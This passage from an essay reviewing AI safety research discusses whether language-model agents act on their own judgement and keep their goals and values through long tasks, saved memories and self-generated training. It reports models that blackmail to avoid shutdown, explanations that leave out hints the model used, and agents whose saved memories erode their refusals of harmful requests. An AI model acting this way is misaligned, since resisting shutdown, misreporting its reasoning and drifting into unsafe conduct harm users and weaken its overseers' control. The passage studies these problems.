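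Schmied and colleagues tested the link between judgement and action more directly in 2025. They had Gemma 2, an open Google model, play a game of finding the best of several slot machines. They explained how to score each machine, with a bonus for machines it had rarely tried, and told it to pick the one with the highest score. Its written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. When it was, the model still chose the best-scoring machine only 21 percent of the time, and 58 percent of the time it chose the one that had paid best so far.

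This is the clearest case of a language model working out the right action and then doing something else. It contradicts the premise that an agent's judgement controls what it does, although the judgement concerned slot machines, not the model's own values. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between judgement and action, so the gap isn't a fixed feature of such models.

Acting without deliberating can even help. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) gave several OpenAI models a similar game with three slot machines. GPT-4 did better when it had to answer immediately than when it reasoned first.

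In another of their experiments, judgement and action went together. They had models start solving equations with a method that couldn't work, then interrupted them at intervals to ask whether they should switch methods. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it actually switched. The older GPT-3.5 didn't show this pattern. This suggests that the link between judgement and action gets stronger as models become more capable, though two models, both now several generations old, are weak evidence of a trend.

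In the blackmail scenarios, too, models often acted in line with their written reasoning. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model that wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but went ahead because being switched off would stop it from serving its goal. Its judgement seems to have controlled its action, and the problem was its values. After training on ethical advice, the model considered the same plan, called it a betrayal of basic principles and complied with the shutdown.

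But written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what determined an act. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that when researchers plant a hint about the answer in a question, models use it but mention it in only a minority of their explanations. Nisbett and Wilson showed in 1977 that people also give confident reasons that weren't the real causes of their choices. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. That will make it harder to find out whether a model judged an act wrong before doing it.

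### Holding a goal through a long task

An agent can also lose its goal while its weights stay the same, because its context keeps growing. In 2025, Arike and colleagues gave a simulated stock trader a goal in its instructions, then exposed it to pressure towards a competing one. All the models they tested drifted to some extent, though the best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. The drift seemed to come partly from the models' growing tendency to continue patterns in their context.

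*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) repeats the exercise with newer models, which must maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund. They resist the pressure well. But when the researchers have them start with the record of a weaker agent that has already drifted, the models often continue in the same way.

In this experiment, the researchers supplied the bad record, so the change came from outside the agent. An agent could also cause the change itself by making a few poor decisions early in a long task, or by taking over work that a cheaper model had begun. The earlier decisions would then serve as precedents, much as breaking one resolution makes a person expect to break the next. The experiment didn't test whether an agent could foresee this and, for example, ask to start over.

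*Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off in long conversations instead of continuing to grow, and that simple reminders of the goal lowered the level. The paper explains this with a model in which new drift and a pull back towards the goal come into balance. As an invented example, suppose each turn adds 2 points of drift while a fifth of the existing drift fades. The total would level off at 10 points, where the amount fading each turn equals the 2 points added. If reminders halved the drift added each turn, the total would level off at 5.

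This is much more reassuring than the exponential losses that Tětek and colleagues showed can occur when many small changes add up. But their agents could replace themselves at every step. A model in a conversation keeps the same weights and can still read its original instructions, so it is less exposed than an agent that saves its changes.

An agent that drifts less from its goals isn't always safer, because it would also hold on to bad goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that an agent's inability to pursue a goal steadily through a long task currently limits the harm it could do by deception.

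### Agents that save what they learn

Some agents do save their changes. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that improve themselves by updating their weights, memory, tools or workflow. In one experiment, an agent built on a large Qwen coding model worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and saved summaries of the strategies it had used. With these summaries in its context, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 percent, and the success rate of those requests rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor produced what the request asked for.

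The agent wrote those summaries itself, which makes this closer to self-modification than anything in ordinary training. It also looks like corruption by the agent's earlier standards, since without the summaries the agent refused nearly all of the same requests. But the researchers built the routine that saved the summaries, and it never prompted the agent to consider how they might affect its later behavior. The agent did not foresee the effect, and the result doesn't show whether it could have.

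A single event can be enough to corrupt an agent's preferences. Shao and colleagues followed a simulated customer-service agent through 100 rounds, testing it every ten. It behaved safely until round 60 and then abruptly got much worse. The logs showed that shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds bring good ratings. Granting the refund was a small decision about one customer, like having a drink on one evening, but what the agent learned from it caused lasting harm.

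They saw the same thing when they wrote the memories themselves, for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over what the user needed in more than 60 percent of cases. In one, a medical agent told someone with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply, because earlier patients had liked being reassured. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases.

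The agents did better when told that memories were only for reference and that they should decide for themselves, though most of the damage remained. The coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4 to 66.9 percent, and unsafe choices in the 40 cases fell from an average of 71.8 to 51.4 percent. So the agents could judge some of these situations correctly when prompted to, but otherwise went along with their memories.

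A reminder did far more when agents were adopting new tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and had agents turn these into tools for their own use. The best model refused 7 percent of the time, but 69 percent when instructed to assess the project's safety first. Some of that gain may come from general suspicion, which would also lead it to reject harmless projects. But the gain suggests that these agents often failed to foresee harm because they hadn't looked for it, and an agent that looks only when told to is poorly placed to protect its values.

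Changes to a workflow can do damage that is hard to foresee. One program searched for the best way to organise a model's work on coding problems and settled on having it write three answers and pick one. With this workflow, the model refused only 5.6 percent of dangerous requests, down from 36.3 percent, apparently because the selection step favoured the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful. The search scored each workflow only on how well it solved coding problems, so it did not penalise a loss of caution.

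Self-editing can also go well. The models that Gallego tested on the whisky puzzle wrote themselves new instructions after a few bad games and stopped drinking. They had feedback on what was going wrong. The agents that lost their caution got feedback on how well they were coding or how customers rated them, which didn't show that they were changing in other ways.

No experiment described here has asked such an agent the Gandhi question directly. Researchers could show an agent a note it was about to save, ask it to predict how often it would refuse harmful requests with that note in memory, and let it decide whether to save it. They could then measure how often it refuses with and without the note. A wrong prediction would show that the agent failed to foresee the note's effect. If it correctly predicted a drop in refusals and saved the note anyway, it would resemble the smoker who knows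 what he is doing, unless it thought the note was worth the drop.

### Choosing what to train on

A model that produces its own training data has more power over its future values than one that only saves notes. In the Absolute Zero method, a single model invents coding problems, tries to solve them and learns from the results. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested became less safe after this training, even though the data contained nothing openly harmful. The decline was gradual, unlike the customer-service agent's collapse. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level.

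The model chose the problems, but not for their effect on its values, which it probably hadn't predicted. A careful reading of the data might not have revealed anything either. The developers who filtered Gemini's training data were looking for particular faults and still couldn't remove them reliably.

Lucassen and colleagues came closer to offering a model a choice about its preferences. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 which of two cards they would rather have in the card game Dominion, and looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5. When the researchers pointed out a cycle and asked GPT-4 whether it wanted to change its preferences to remove it, GPT-4 said yes every time, under six wordings of the question.

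They take this as a warning that a more capable model might also abandon its good values if it examined them and found them unstable. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show it. The cards were only a means of winning, so a cycle among them was a mistake by the model's own standards, and correcting it would not be corruption. The model's answer also didn't change its weights. A stronger test would involve something the model valued for its own sake and put its decision into effect.

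Models can already retrain other models with some skill. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery. The agents searched the literature, proposed data and methods, trained a target model for about half an hour at a time and kept what improved its scores. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours, and the improvements carried over to new tests and larger models.

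These agents succeeded by trying things and measuring the results, so they didn't need to forecast each result accurately. An agent with permission to train its own successor could test each candidate the same way before handing over to it. It would then have a choice about the change and evidence about its effects, which most language models now lack. But it would have to know which values to test for, and Sonnet 4.5 did very well on the blackmail test while misbehaving elsewhere.
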